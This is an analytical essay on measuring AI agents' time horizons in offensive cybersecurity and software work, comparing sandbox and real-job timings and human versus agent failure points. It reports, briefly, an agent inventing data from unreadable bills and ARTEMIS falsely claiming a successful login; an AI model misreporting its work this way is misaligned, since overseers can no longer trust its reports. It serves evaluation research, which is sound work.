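Timing people is expensive, so most studies use expert estimates of how long the untimed tasks would take. METR compared its estimates with the times of people who later completed the same tasks, and found 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. A single timed success is somewhat more informative, with a corresponding factor of three. The comparison covers only tasks that somebody finished, but evaluators need estimates most for tasks that nobody has finished, and they can't check those estimates.

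Some of METR's figures come from trial runs instead. No timed attempt at the HCAST contributor's task succeeded, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor trusts the tester's honesty but still finds the incentive worrying.

Competition records are a free source of real completion times for difficult puzzles. But first-solve or "first blood" times come from the fastest team and may not reflect continuous work on one puzzle. The team may have split up to work on several puzzles at once, or solved others before starting this one, so the recorded time can be shorter or longer than one person's working time.

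An evaluator with a full competition record can use solve times other than the first. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a March 2025 contest in which 8,129 human teams registered and AI agents competed on a separate track. It calculates a 50% time horizon for the agents against the top 1% of human teams. A lower-ranked group would be closer to typical practitioners but would bring back the problem of unfinished attempts, because fewer than half of the registered teams solved anything.

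AISI's suite of short cyber tasks mixes timed attempts with estimates, and the six longest tasks have the fewest timed attempts. As of May 2026, AISI put each of these six at eight to 12 hours. There were also few tasks left that the newest models failed. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. If a model never fails, the formula keeps fitting better as h increases, so the data put no upper limit on the model's horizon.

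In February 2026, AISI estimated that its 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on the choice of models, but it doesn't test the human times, which stayed the same in every version of the calculation.

The 20 hours that AISI gives for The Last Ones is also an estimate. If AISI's estimates are about as accurate as METR's, the true time has an 80% chance of lying between 5 and 80 hours. METR's accuracy figure comes mostly from software tasks that take a few hours, so an estimate for a 32-step attack could be more or less accurate. The same uncertainty applies to r(human). If a comparable real intrusion took practitioners 60 hours, the 20-hour estimate would give a ratio of 3, but the 5-to-80-hour interval would allow anything from 0.75 to 12. Someone would have to time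 practitioners in The Last Ones before an evaluator could say whether it is quicker or slower than real work.

### From six minutes to three hours

Two studies of offensive cybersecurity show how much the method can matter. Peters (2025) found that the best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes. The successor study, published by Lyptus Research in 2026, found horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*).

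| | Peters (2025) | Lyptus Research (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Terminal commands and capture-the-flag tasks | The same collections, plus two that use flaws in real software |
| Human times | First solves for 40 tasks, estimates for the rest | Estimates calibrated by ten security professionals |
| Limit on the agent | 15 or 25 tool calls | 2 million tokens |
| Best models | o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 |
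| 50% horizon | About 6 minutes | 3.1 and 3.2 hours |
| Doubling time since 2019 | About 5 months | 9.8 months |

Peters had first-solve times only for Cybench. For the other capture-the-flag collections, he gave Claude 4 Opus those times as reference points and had it estimate the rest. He reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters is a software engineer, not a security professional, and says he relied more on the AI as the tasks got longer. In late 2025 he announced plans to pay a security expert for estimates, run each model three to five times per task instead of once, and add tasks from outside hacking competitions.

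The horizon rose by a factor of about 32, or five doublings, between the two studies, whose best models were released at most about ten months apart. Lyptus puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.4 in ten months, which leaves a factor of roughly nine unexplained. Some of this is probably real progress, because the newest models are above the trend line, but most of it presumably comes from the change of method. Slower and more typical human times would lengthen the horizon, and so would a more generous limit on the agent. The two studies alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. Lyptus also tested o3, so comparing its horizon in the two datasets would at least separate the effect of the method from that of the models.

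The two studies disagree far more about the oldest models than about recent ones, so the change of method didn't multiply all the horizons by a constant, either. At Peters's rate, a horizon of six minutes in spring 2025 implies less than a tenth of a second for GPT-2 in late 2019. Lyptus gives GPT-2 about 30 seconds, according to the chart that The Decoder reproduces. The doubling time since 2019 rose from about 5 months to 9.8, whereas a constant factor would have left it about the same. The doubling times look similar only if one compares Peters's whole series with the part of Lyptus's that begins in 2024.

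### Objections to METR's human times

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human times are too flawed to use. He writes that HCAST participants earned $50 to $100 an hour on top of their bonuses, so they made more money by working slowly. Only the fastest person on each task got the largest bonus, and he thinks the average participant had little hope of winning it.

The incentives were less one-sided than this suggests. The speed bonus was the participant's hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time on the task, so someone earning $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average would get $300 for being fastest. An extra hour of dawdling earns $75, so it pays only if it reduces the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. Witkin calculates that there were only about three successful attempts per task, so that chance was not negligible.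 A participant who finished early could also start another paid task and lose no pay. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of the opposite problem, with participants rushing or giving up. METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared, and its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons doesn't discuss pay.

Witkin also objects that the participants, mostly recruited through METR's own network, often lacked the relevant expertise, and that people who knew the code finished METR's internal tasks several times faster. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. But it also acknowledges that leaving out failed attempts makes the times too short. Nobody has measured both effects on the same tasks, so it isn't clear which is larger.

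A constant error would not change the doubling time, but Witkin expects specialists to save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, METR has overestimated both the length of the long tasks and the speed of progress. METR replies that its tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length, so such an error could not change the trend much. The arithmetic supports this. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of four relative to the shortest, with the error growing evenly in between, about two of those doublings would be spurious, and a doubling time of seven months should have been a little over eight.

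The recent trend is less protected because it covers only a few doublings, all among the longer tasks. METR reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, warned that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts. METR could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

There are also few long tasks of any kind. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. A reply to the post notes that the trend also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar results from other data. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't make any one model's horizon more precise.

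METR has since enlarged its suite to about 230 tasks, but a handful of tasks can still change the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR attributes the gap mainly to the model's high scores on the public RE-Bench tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

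Witkin is right that METR's published error margins leave out the uncertainty in the human times, as METR also says. The margins are already wide without it, running from under 2 hours to over 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. But Witkin goes too far in saying that no meaningful conclusion can be drawn from the graph. METR says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. Even if the noise correction cut only the newest models' horizons, and by the full 60%, horizons would still have more than doubled. His objections weaken a claim such as "this model can do five-hour tasks" far more, because the five hours depend directly on who did the timed work and under what terms.

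### Scoring difficulty without timing anyone

Completion times can't measure difficulty when nobody knows whether a task has a solution. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, agents try to break into phones, databases and other real systems with no planted flaws. A security expert might work for months on such a target and find nothing, so there may be no completion time to record. Irregular scores the difficulty instead, once before the agent runs and again afterwards.

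According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the first score depends on features of the target and the agent's starting position. These include the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how closely researchers have already examined the system, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are. For a physical device, Irregular starts with the closest software it can score, such as the browser if the attack begins with a web address. It then multiplies that score by factors for the point of entry, the objective and the device's settings. Each challenge falls into one of four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

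After the run, Irregular compares the prediction with what the agent did. A full solution must produce proof, usually a hidden string that appears only once the attack has worked. Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial progress. On one phone, for example, it installs an app with a unique name. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if that name turns up in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past the browser's limits. Experts review cases that a program can't decide.

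A single prediction may be badly wrong, so Irregular judges a model by its results across the whole set of challenges. It also compares models only on the same version of the set and at the same time. A challenge can suddenly become easy if someone publishes the flaw. This affects human baselines too, because a time recorded before publication no longer reflects the task's difficulty.

The second score can become circular because it measures how hard a challenge was for the agents that attempted it. If Irregular moved every challenge that agents solved into a lower band, the bands would only reflect what is easy for agents. The predictions made before the run offer some protection, provided Irregular publishes them alongside the revised scores. But neither score is in hours, so a model's success on Medium challenges can't be converted into a time horizon or used to calculate r(human). To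 relate the scores to hours, Irregular could time practitioners on the Easy challenges, which people have a reasonable chance of finishing.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an extension of its scoring system for attacks with many stages. The extension gives a separate score to each capability that a scenario requires, so that readers can see which parts are hard. A single total, like the 20 hours for The Last Ones, doesn't show whether the work was spread evenly over the 32 steps or one step took half the time.

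## Comparing sandbox times with real professional work

Calculating the ratio r(human) requires people's times on real work as well as their times in the sandbox. An evaluator can get the real-work times in four ways, each of which controls for something different.

| Where the real time comes from | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders do the same task | The task | How well people know the system |
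| Time logs from past jobs | The pressures and interruptions of real work | The task, and what people chose to log |
| Typical contract lengths | The kind of work | The task, and whether the time was enough |
| A sandbox copy of a finished job | The task, if the copy is faithful | The people, and the benefit of hindsight |

If insiders, who already work on the system, do the same task as outsiders, the gap between their times comes from differences between the people. Time logs record work done under real conditions, but a security firm's past jobs will rarely match the sandbox closely, and a log that lists hours per client doesn't show how long each step took.

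Contract lengths are easy to find, but they don't show how long an attack takes. Clients buy testing time in advance, and testers work all of it regardless of when, or whether, they get in. Lin and colleagues report that most penetration tests last one to two weeks, or roughly 40 to 80 working hours. That is 2 to 4 times AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones, but the ratio means very little because it compares the time a client budgeted with the estimated time an attack takes.

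Copying a finished job into a sandbox keeps the task close to the original, and the real time may already be on record. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, used this method with 18 issues (reported bugs or requested features) from two large open-source software projects. METR returned each project to its state before the fix, installed everything the work required and gave the issue to an agent. The projects' maintainers, who manage the code, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on these issues, averaging 1.3 hours. This compares an agent in the sandbox with people at work, so to calculate r(human), METR would also have needed new people to attempt the sandbox copies, since the maintainers would remember their own solutions.

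The solution to a finished job is often public. METR discarded several runs in which the agent found the original fix on GitHub. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that contributors and maintainers often work out a change in long exchanges, so the original description, the final code and the tests may not fit together as a self-contained task. Tests written to check one particular change can also be too strict. Anyone attempting the recreated task may then lose time to a mismatch that the original developer never faced.

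### How missing context lengthens sandbox times

Kwa and colleagues compared insiders and outsiders directly. They took five recent issues that METR staff had to resolve anyway in one of METR's own software projects, and recorded how long the maintainers needed. METR's outside contractors then attempted some of the same issues, and maintainers graded the results as if reviewing a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant they could merge the change (add it to the project) as it stood, 0.75 meant it had only trivial faults, 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first, and 0 meant it needed a fundamental rewrite.

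| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1, on a slightly different version |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which puts r(human) between about 0.05 and 0.2. But this range comes from only four pairs of times, three of them for jobs that took a maintainer five minutes.

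Kwa and colleagues attribute the gap to context, the information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. A maintainer can guess the cause of a bug from similar past bugs and knows where in the code to look, while a contractor has to work this out during the timed task. Some contractors also had to look up the tools and techniques that the project used. The sandbox time therefore includes learning that a permanent employee did months or years ago, so it overstates how long the work would take that employee.

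Judging by the table, this learning seems closer to adding a fixed amount of time to each job than to multiplying the job's length. The contractors needed 64 to 93 extra minutes on each issue, about 80 on average. If learning always added 80 minutes, a job that takes an insider eight hours would take an outsider 9 hours 20 minutes. If it multiplied the time by 12, the geometric mean of the four ratios, the job would take 96 hours. Four pairs are too few to tell which pattern holds, especially since the contractor on the longest issue didn't produce a usable solution and would have needed more time to do so.

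Timings on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks from open-source projects, show the same pattern. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, and between two and three hours on two tasks estimated at one to four hours. Unfamiliarity with the code slowed the contractors a lot on the short tasks but had no visible effect on the long ones.

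If contractors need a fixed amount of time to get context on each task, that would matter for how people interpret time horizons. In a discussion of *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, the post's writer argues that if a model succeeds at half of all 50-minute tasks, readers should discount the 50 minutes substantially, because METR's participants lacked context. The writer concedes that this might make progress look faster, and it certainly would if the time spent on context were fixed. For example, if contractors spend 80 minutes of every task on context, a model whose horizon doubles from 100 to 200 contractor minutes has gone from 20 to 120 insider minutes, a sixfold increase.

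The time it takes to learn a system varies by system, and Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often take weeks to become useful at a real company. They also think METR's contractors are much more skilled than the average engineer, which shortens the sandbox times and partly offsets the effect of missing context.

For a simulated attack, it may be right to use the times of people who lack context, because a criminal who breaks into a company has probably never seen its network before, and neither has a newly hired penetration tester. An outsider's time is too long if the sandbox is supposed to represent a malicious employee or the company's own security team.

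### What sandboxes leave out

Real jobs also include work that sandboxes lack, so sandbox times underestimate how long real jobs take. An intruder who wants to stay hidden may spread a scan over days, even though a noisy scan would take minutes. A penetration tester may have to ask the client before touching a fragile server and then wait for an answer. Testers also lose time on the many machines in real networks that turn out to be no use to them. Afterwards the tester has to remove their tools, check their findings and write a report.

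METR's tasks, which participants attempt alone, omit most of this. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that few require careful use of a limited resource and that very few penalize a single mistake. The environments mostly change only when the participant acts. There seem to be no published figures for how many hours stealth, approvals or waiting add to a penetration test, so any estimate of this error is a guess.

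The two errors can cancel out. Suppose a contractor takes 10 hours over a sandbox task and spends 4 of them learning how the system works. An insider doing the same job in the company skips those 4 hours but spends 4 on approvals and clean-up that the sandbox leaves out, so the real job also takes 10 hours. The ratio r(human) is exactly 1, even though 40% of the hours in each setting go to work that the other doesn't include. An agent that reads documentation in seconds but is bad at clean-up would perform much better in this sandbox than in the real job.

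In the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre describes a pilot that shows some of the missing work. In weekly sessions over a month, teams from nine public bodies used frontier models to search the government's own published code for vulnerabilities. They reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let an outsider bypass a login or run code remotely. The teams scanned code and did not attack live networks, so the pilot can't show how long a real intrusion takes.

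Some of the 407 weaknesses turned out to be covered by compensating controls, which are safeguards elsewhere in the system that stop an attacker from exploiting the flaw. In one case the agent itself downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. Capture-the-flag tasks rarely require this judgement, because the designer plants a flaw that works. In a real system, somebody has to find out whether a flaw matters, which often requires knowing how the organisation has set things up.

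The agents also produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them. One team ran each project through six AI stages that challenged each other's conclusions, and a team member still checked every line. The findings then had to go through each department's normal process for prioritising and installing fixes. The centre spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, but the UK Government gives no figure for staff hours. An evaluator would need that figure to work out how long the whole job took.

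### From passing the tests to finishing the job

METR has measured some of the clean-up in software. On its 18 copied issues, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (proposed changes to the code) by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would take 42 minutes on average to fix a patch. For the four patches that passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers spent on an average issue.

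Every patch had at least three kinds of fault. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. A mature project with hundreds of contributors requires good tests and documentation, but a small private project might not. METR calls the repair times very rough because the reviewers had not written the original code and worked by comparing each patch with the human solution.

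The 38% success rate also suggests that lacking context adds a fixed amount of time to an issue rather than multiplying it. METR's formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about an hour in contractor time. If outsiders needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, an average issue would take a contractor between 6.5 and 23 hours, and the formula (with b = 1) predicts a success rate between 4% and 13%. If they instead needed a fixed 80 minutes extra, the issue would take about 2.6 hours and the predicted rate is 28%, well within the margin of error of the 38%. This is only modest support for a fixed delay, because the two projects are unusually well documented.

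In a follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% scores 50%. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

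The two studies aren't comparable, so the rise from none of 15 to about half can't be read as rapid progress. The human fixes in the newer study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the older one. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had counted against nearly every patch in 2025. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of work that maintainers would accept. It suggests measuring how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, including revisions. An evaluator would need the same figure for r(agent).

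Results for newer models are scarce. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a vendor's summary of a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest subset, the highest of any model. More than 20 maintainers set the standard for acceptance. Since the figure covers only the hardest tasks, it can't show whether models have improved since METR's study.

Merged patches also sometimes need more work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged patches by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human patches in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original patch also wrote about 70% of the fixes, so much of this clean-up took little human effort. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents claimed made software faster and found that nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

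Rejection is also an imperfect measure of ability. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes and attributed failures to merge partly to failing tests and incomplete work, but also to timing and how the project organised its work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 patches by hand and likewise concluded that the final decision alone is not enough to judge an agent. Evaluators who use acceptance as the endpoint should record why maintainers rejected a patch.

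### Rating tasks for messiness

METR also tried to measure how far its tasks fall short of real work. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder for agents. A task gets one point for each property it has, such as an opponent who exploits weak play, an environment that changes by itself, success criteria that the instructions don't fully state, no way to check an answer, or a situation in which people could easily make an irreversible mistake.

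The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rate that task length did not explain. This pattern can't be extended to real work with any confidence, because a job that scores 12 is outside the range METR measured.

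The raters chose properties they thought would be hard for the models of the time, so the ratings probably exaggerate the effect and may fit later models less well. Agents improved at about the same pace on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is evidence that progress is not confined to clean tasks, at least within the range of messiness METR covered.

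METR tested the effect of messiness by making one task messier. In the original task, participants had to find a fact in a collection of files, and the question named the report that contained it. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the report's name from the question. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the report had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

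This is one task, but it shows why the human ratio can mislead. The tidy sandbox made the job harder for o1. But if the scrambled version is the realistic one, r(human) is 2.2, and an evaluator would conclude that the tidy sandbox makes the job look too easy.

### Why eight sandbox hours do not earn 24 real ones

Multiplying every sandbox result by r(human) as a correction can give misleading estimates. In an example with invented numbers, practitioners complete a simulated attack in 8 hours and the comparable real job in 24, so r(human) is 3. An agent completes the simulated attack in half of its attempts. An evaluator applying the correction would multiply 8 by 3 and credit the agent with a 50% chance of completing a 24-hour real job.

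| Part of the job | Sandbox | Real job |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the network and attacking it | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Dead ends | 0 | 5 hours |
| Working slowly to avoid detection | 0 | 6 hours |
| Waiting for answers and approvals | 0 | 3 hours |
| Clean-up and report | 0 | 2 hours |
| Total | 8 hours | 24 hours |

The sandbox tested the agent only on the first row. If the other 16 hours were all waiting, the agent would take longer, but its success rate would still be 50%. If they were more exploring and attacking, the real job would be equivalent to a 24-hour sandbox task, for which METR's formula (again with b = 1) gives an agent with an 8-hour horizon a 25% success rate.

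The hours in the table combine different kinds of work. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time in the sandbox and can handle the dead ends and waiting of a real job. If it has a 60% chance of staying undetected and an 80% chance of cleaning up and writing a report the client accepts, and these chances are independent, it completes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of real jobs. A second agent with the same sandbox score but a 95% chance at each of those two steps completes 45%. Both agents have the same r(human) because it describes people. The real success rate could even exceed 50% if the real network has an easier way in than the simulated one.

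The best agents already have time horizons longer than eight hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's daily work, because METR's test tasks need little context and have clear instructions.

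Multiplying hours by a fixed factor is doubtful even within the sandbox. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the time by ten. Tripling a task's human time likewise doesn't add a fixed amount of difficulty. Evaluators would apply the factor to long tasks, which also have few timed human attempts. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists at eight hours or more.

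An evaluator can do better by timing each part of the real job separately and adding the missing parts to the sandbox, starting with those an agent could fail. In the example, including a defender who watches for intruders would add the 6 hours of slow, careful work to the sandbox. Practitioners would then need 14 hours there, r(human) would fall from 3 to 1.7, and the agent's score would depend on whether it can stay hidden.

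## Comparing where people and agents get stuck

Practitioners and agents can fail at a simulated attack equally often but have trouble with different parts of it. A total time or success rate doesn't show this, so some evaluators also look at failure points, the steps at which a person or an agent stops making progress. If people and agents stop at the same steps for the same reasons, the sandbox's omissions and errors are more likely to affect both alike, and r(human) is a better substitute for r(agent).

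### Recording the last step and the cause

To find failure points, an evaluator splits the task into milestones that a program can check, such as "has an administrator's password" or "has run a command on the database server". The program logs when each attempt reaches each milestone. A reviewer then reads the transcript or watches the recording from the last milestone reached and picks a cause from a fixed list. Because picking a cause takes judgement, a second reviewer should independently classify some of the same attempts.

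What a failure means can depend on the last milestone reached. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the ordinary IT steps of the Cooling Tower range, as Claude Mythos Preview had. Its failure is therefore little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Having a few practitioners attempt the same range would show whether those IT steps stop people too.

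Different models can fail for different reasons. Kwa and colleagues classified the causes of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, and o1 did so in 2. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

Some causes of failure have nothing to do with the environment. People fail because they have the wrong specialism or because another task pays better, and agents sometimes refuse the task. When Lin and colleagues ran agents on a university network, Claude Code and MAPTA found nothing because their models refused. The same models worked without refusing inside ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues built.

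A milestone list covers only the routes its designers expected. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let agents skip the outer machines, so a log of planned steps would have missed some of their progress. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI also saw the two Astra models carry out original security research in that range, the first time it had seen a model do so. An agent that invents its own method may look stuck for hours before it succeeds.

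The log should also be based on the state of the sandbox, not on the agent's account of its work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on office and software tasks. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the steps of each attempt, and the labels for agents' steps often just repeated the instruction, such as extracting data from receipts, even when the agent had invented the data. A milestone that checks only whether the spreadsheet exists would count the made-up amounts as a success.

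Leftovers from earlier attempts can also hide where an agent would get stuck. RAND observed one model using progress that another model had made on the same target. Unless the evaluator resets the sandbox between attempts, an agent may pass a step that it could not have passed alone.

### Four patterns in an invented range

Suppose ten practitioners and ten agent runs attempt a range with four steps. For each step, the table counts only the attempts that reached it.

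| Step | People who stalled | Agent runs that stalled | Possible explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a password in a shared folder | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The step is easy in real life too, or the clue is too obvious | Ask practitioners how often they find such passwords at work, and where |
| Change a setting on an administrator's web page | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Agents are bad at graphical pages, or their browser doesn't work in the sandbox | Offer the same setting through the command line and rerun |
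| Reverse-engineer a program | 6 of 10 | 0 of 3 | The people lack the specialism or their usual tools, or the agent has seen the puzzle before | Bring in specialists with their own tools, and give agents a newly written program |
| Break into the database | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | The step is hard, or it is broken | Run the designer's own solution from the attacker's position |

People and agents both have a success rate of zero, but they mostly get stuck in different places. The database is the only place where both get stuck, and the simplest explanation there is a fault in the range. Running the designer's solution takes little time, so an evaluator should do it before drawing conclusions from a shared failure.

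The counts also get smaller with every step, and only three agent runs reached the reverse-engineering step. If agents stalled there 60% of the time, as people did, all three runs would still get through about 6% of the time, or about a third of the time if the true stall rate were 30%. The attempts that reach a late step are also the stronger ones. An evaluator can address both problems by saving a copy of the range just after the web page and having new people and new agent runs start from there.

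Wang and colleagues did something similar with an agent that got stuck finding its input files in a data analysis task. After a person collected the files, the agent completed the analysis correctly, so the failure was in the file search. Giving the agent a record of how people had done the whole task didn't help here, presumably because it already knew the steps but couldn't carry one of them out.

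### Professionals and agents on a live network

The best evidence on where people and agents get stuck in real work comes from Lin and colleagues' test on a live university network. Seven of the network's 12 subnets are open to the public internet, and the other five require the university's private connection. The ten professionals and the agents used the same kind of virtual machine and accounts with student permissions. Software recorded each professional's screen, commands, active window and network connections. The professionals also typed short notes on why they were pursuing a target, which helps a reviewer categorize the causes of failures.

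There was no single goal, so Lin and colleagues scored each valid vulnerability and added up the scores:

Exploited: detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty + severity

Only confirmed: detection difficulty - 0.2 × exploitation difficulty + severity

Both difficulties are scored from 1 to 10. Severity adds 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informative finding. Logging in to a Dell server-management device with its factory password earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. Confirming that a WordPress site had an outdated plugin, without exploiting it, earned 2 - 0.2 × 8 + 3 = 3.4 points.

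The table shows the top three professionals and every agent that found anything.

| | Total score | From severity | From difficulty | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 111.4 | 44 | 67.4 | 13 of 13 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 95.2 | 54 | 41.2 | 9 of 11 |
| Professional 2 | 90.0 | 45 | 45.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Professional 4 | 85.8 | 64 | 21.8 | 13 of 13 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 29 | 24.2 | 6 of 11 |
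| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | 26 | 12.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 13 | 10.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | 12 | 7.4 | 4 of 5 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall. But the order depends on the scoring formula. On severity alone, Professional 4 would have come first and Professional 1 fourth. The formula also doesn't deduct points for invalid reports, which favours agents, since only 66% of their findings were valid, compared with about 97% of the professionals'.

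An agent can report reaching a milestone that it hasn't reached. ARTEMIS, for example, tried default passwords on a web page, received the code for a successful request, and wrongly reported that it had logged in. The page had only sent it back to the login form, which a person would have seen at once.

Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen on a web page. ARTEMIS looked up known flaws in TinyPilot, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. The best professionals tended to dig deeper after a discovery, while ARTEMIS usually submitted it immediately. The missed flaw was worth 10 points, too few to change the rank of either version of ARTEMIS, so a ranking by total score would not have revealed this failure.

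Both versions of ARTEMIS also connected to an old Dell management server that the professionals gave up on. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line with an option that skips the security check. ARTEMIS also followed up leads more consistently. One professional noted a directory server worth investigating and never returned to it, while ARTEMIS could send a sub-agent to probe each lead in the background.

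Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws that people had found and it had missed. They gave it hints at five levels of detail, with one run of up to two hours at each level. ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once, so they conclude that it has more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it. This conclusion fits the email flaw, which ARTEMIS found at the three most detailed levels, better than the database flaw, which it found only with the most detailed hint. For TinyPilot, the study's text reports successes with the medium and high hints, but its results table shows them with the medium hint and when ARTEMIS was told only which machine to examine. If the table is right, ARTEMIS could handle the graphical page and missed the flaw only because it had not examined the page closely enough.

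The comparison rests on single runs by agents and on ten people with very different approaches. Most vulnerabilities were found by only one or two of the professionals, so it means little if none of them found a particular one. If one professional in ten would have got into the old Dell server, a group of ten would still miss it about 35% of the time. Professional 1 had also done a good deal of reconnaissance before the official start.

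The test was easier than a real attack because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. As a result, nobody got stuck by being caught by the defenders. The test was also harder than a normal engagement because the professionals had far less time, and they might have found some of what they missed with more time.

### A large contest with people behind the agents

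NeuroGrid, a capture-the-flag contest in November 2025, provides data on far more attempts, but under much less controlled conditions. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, set 36 challenges in nine fields over 72 hours. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human teams with 120 AI-assisted teams that each attempted at least one challenge.

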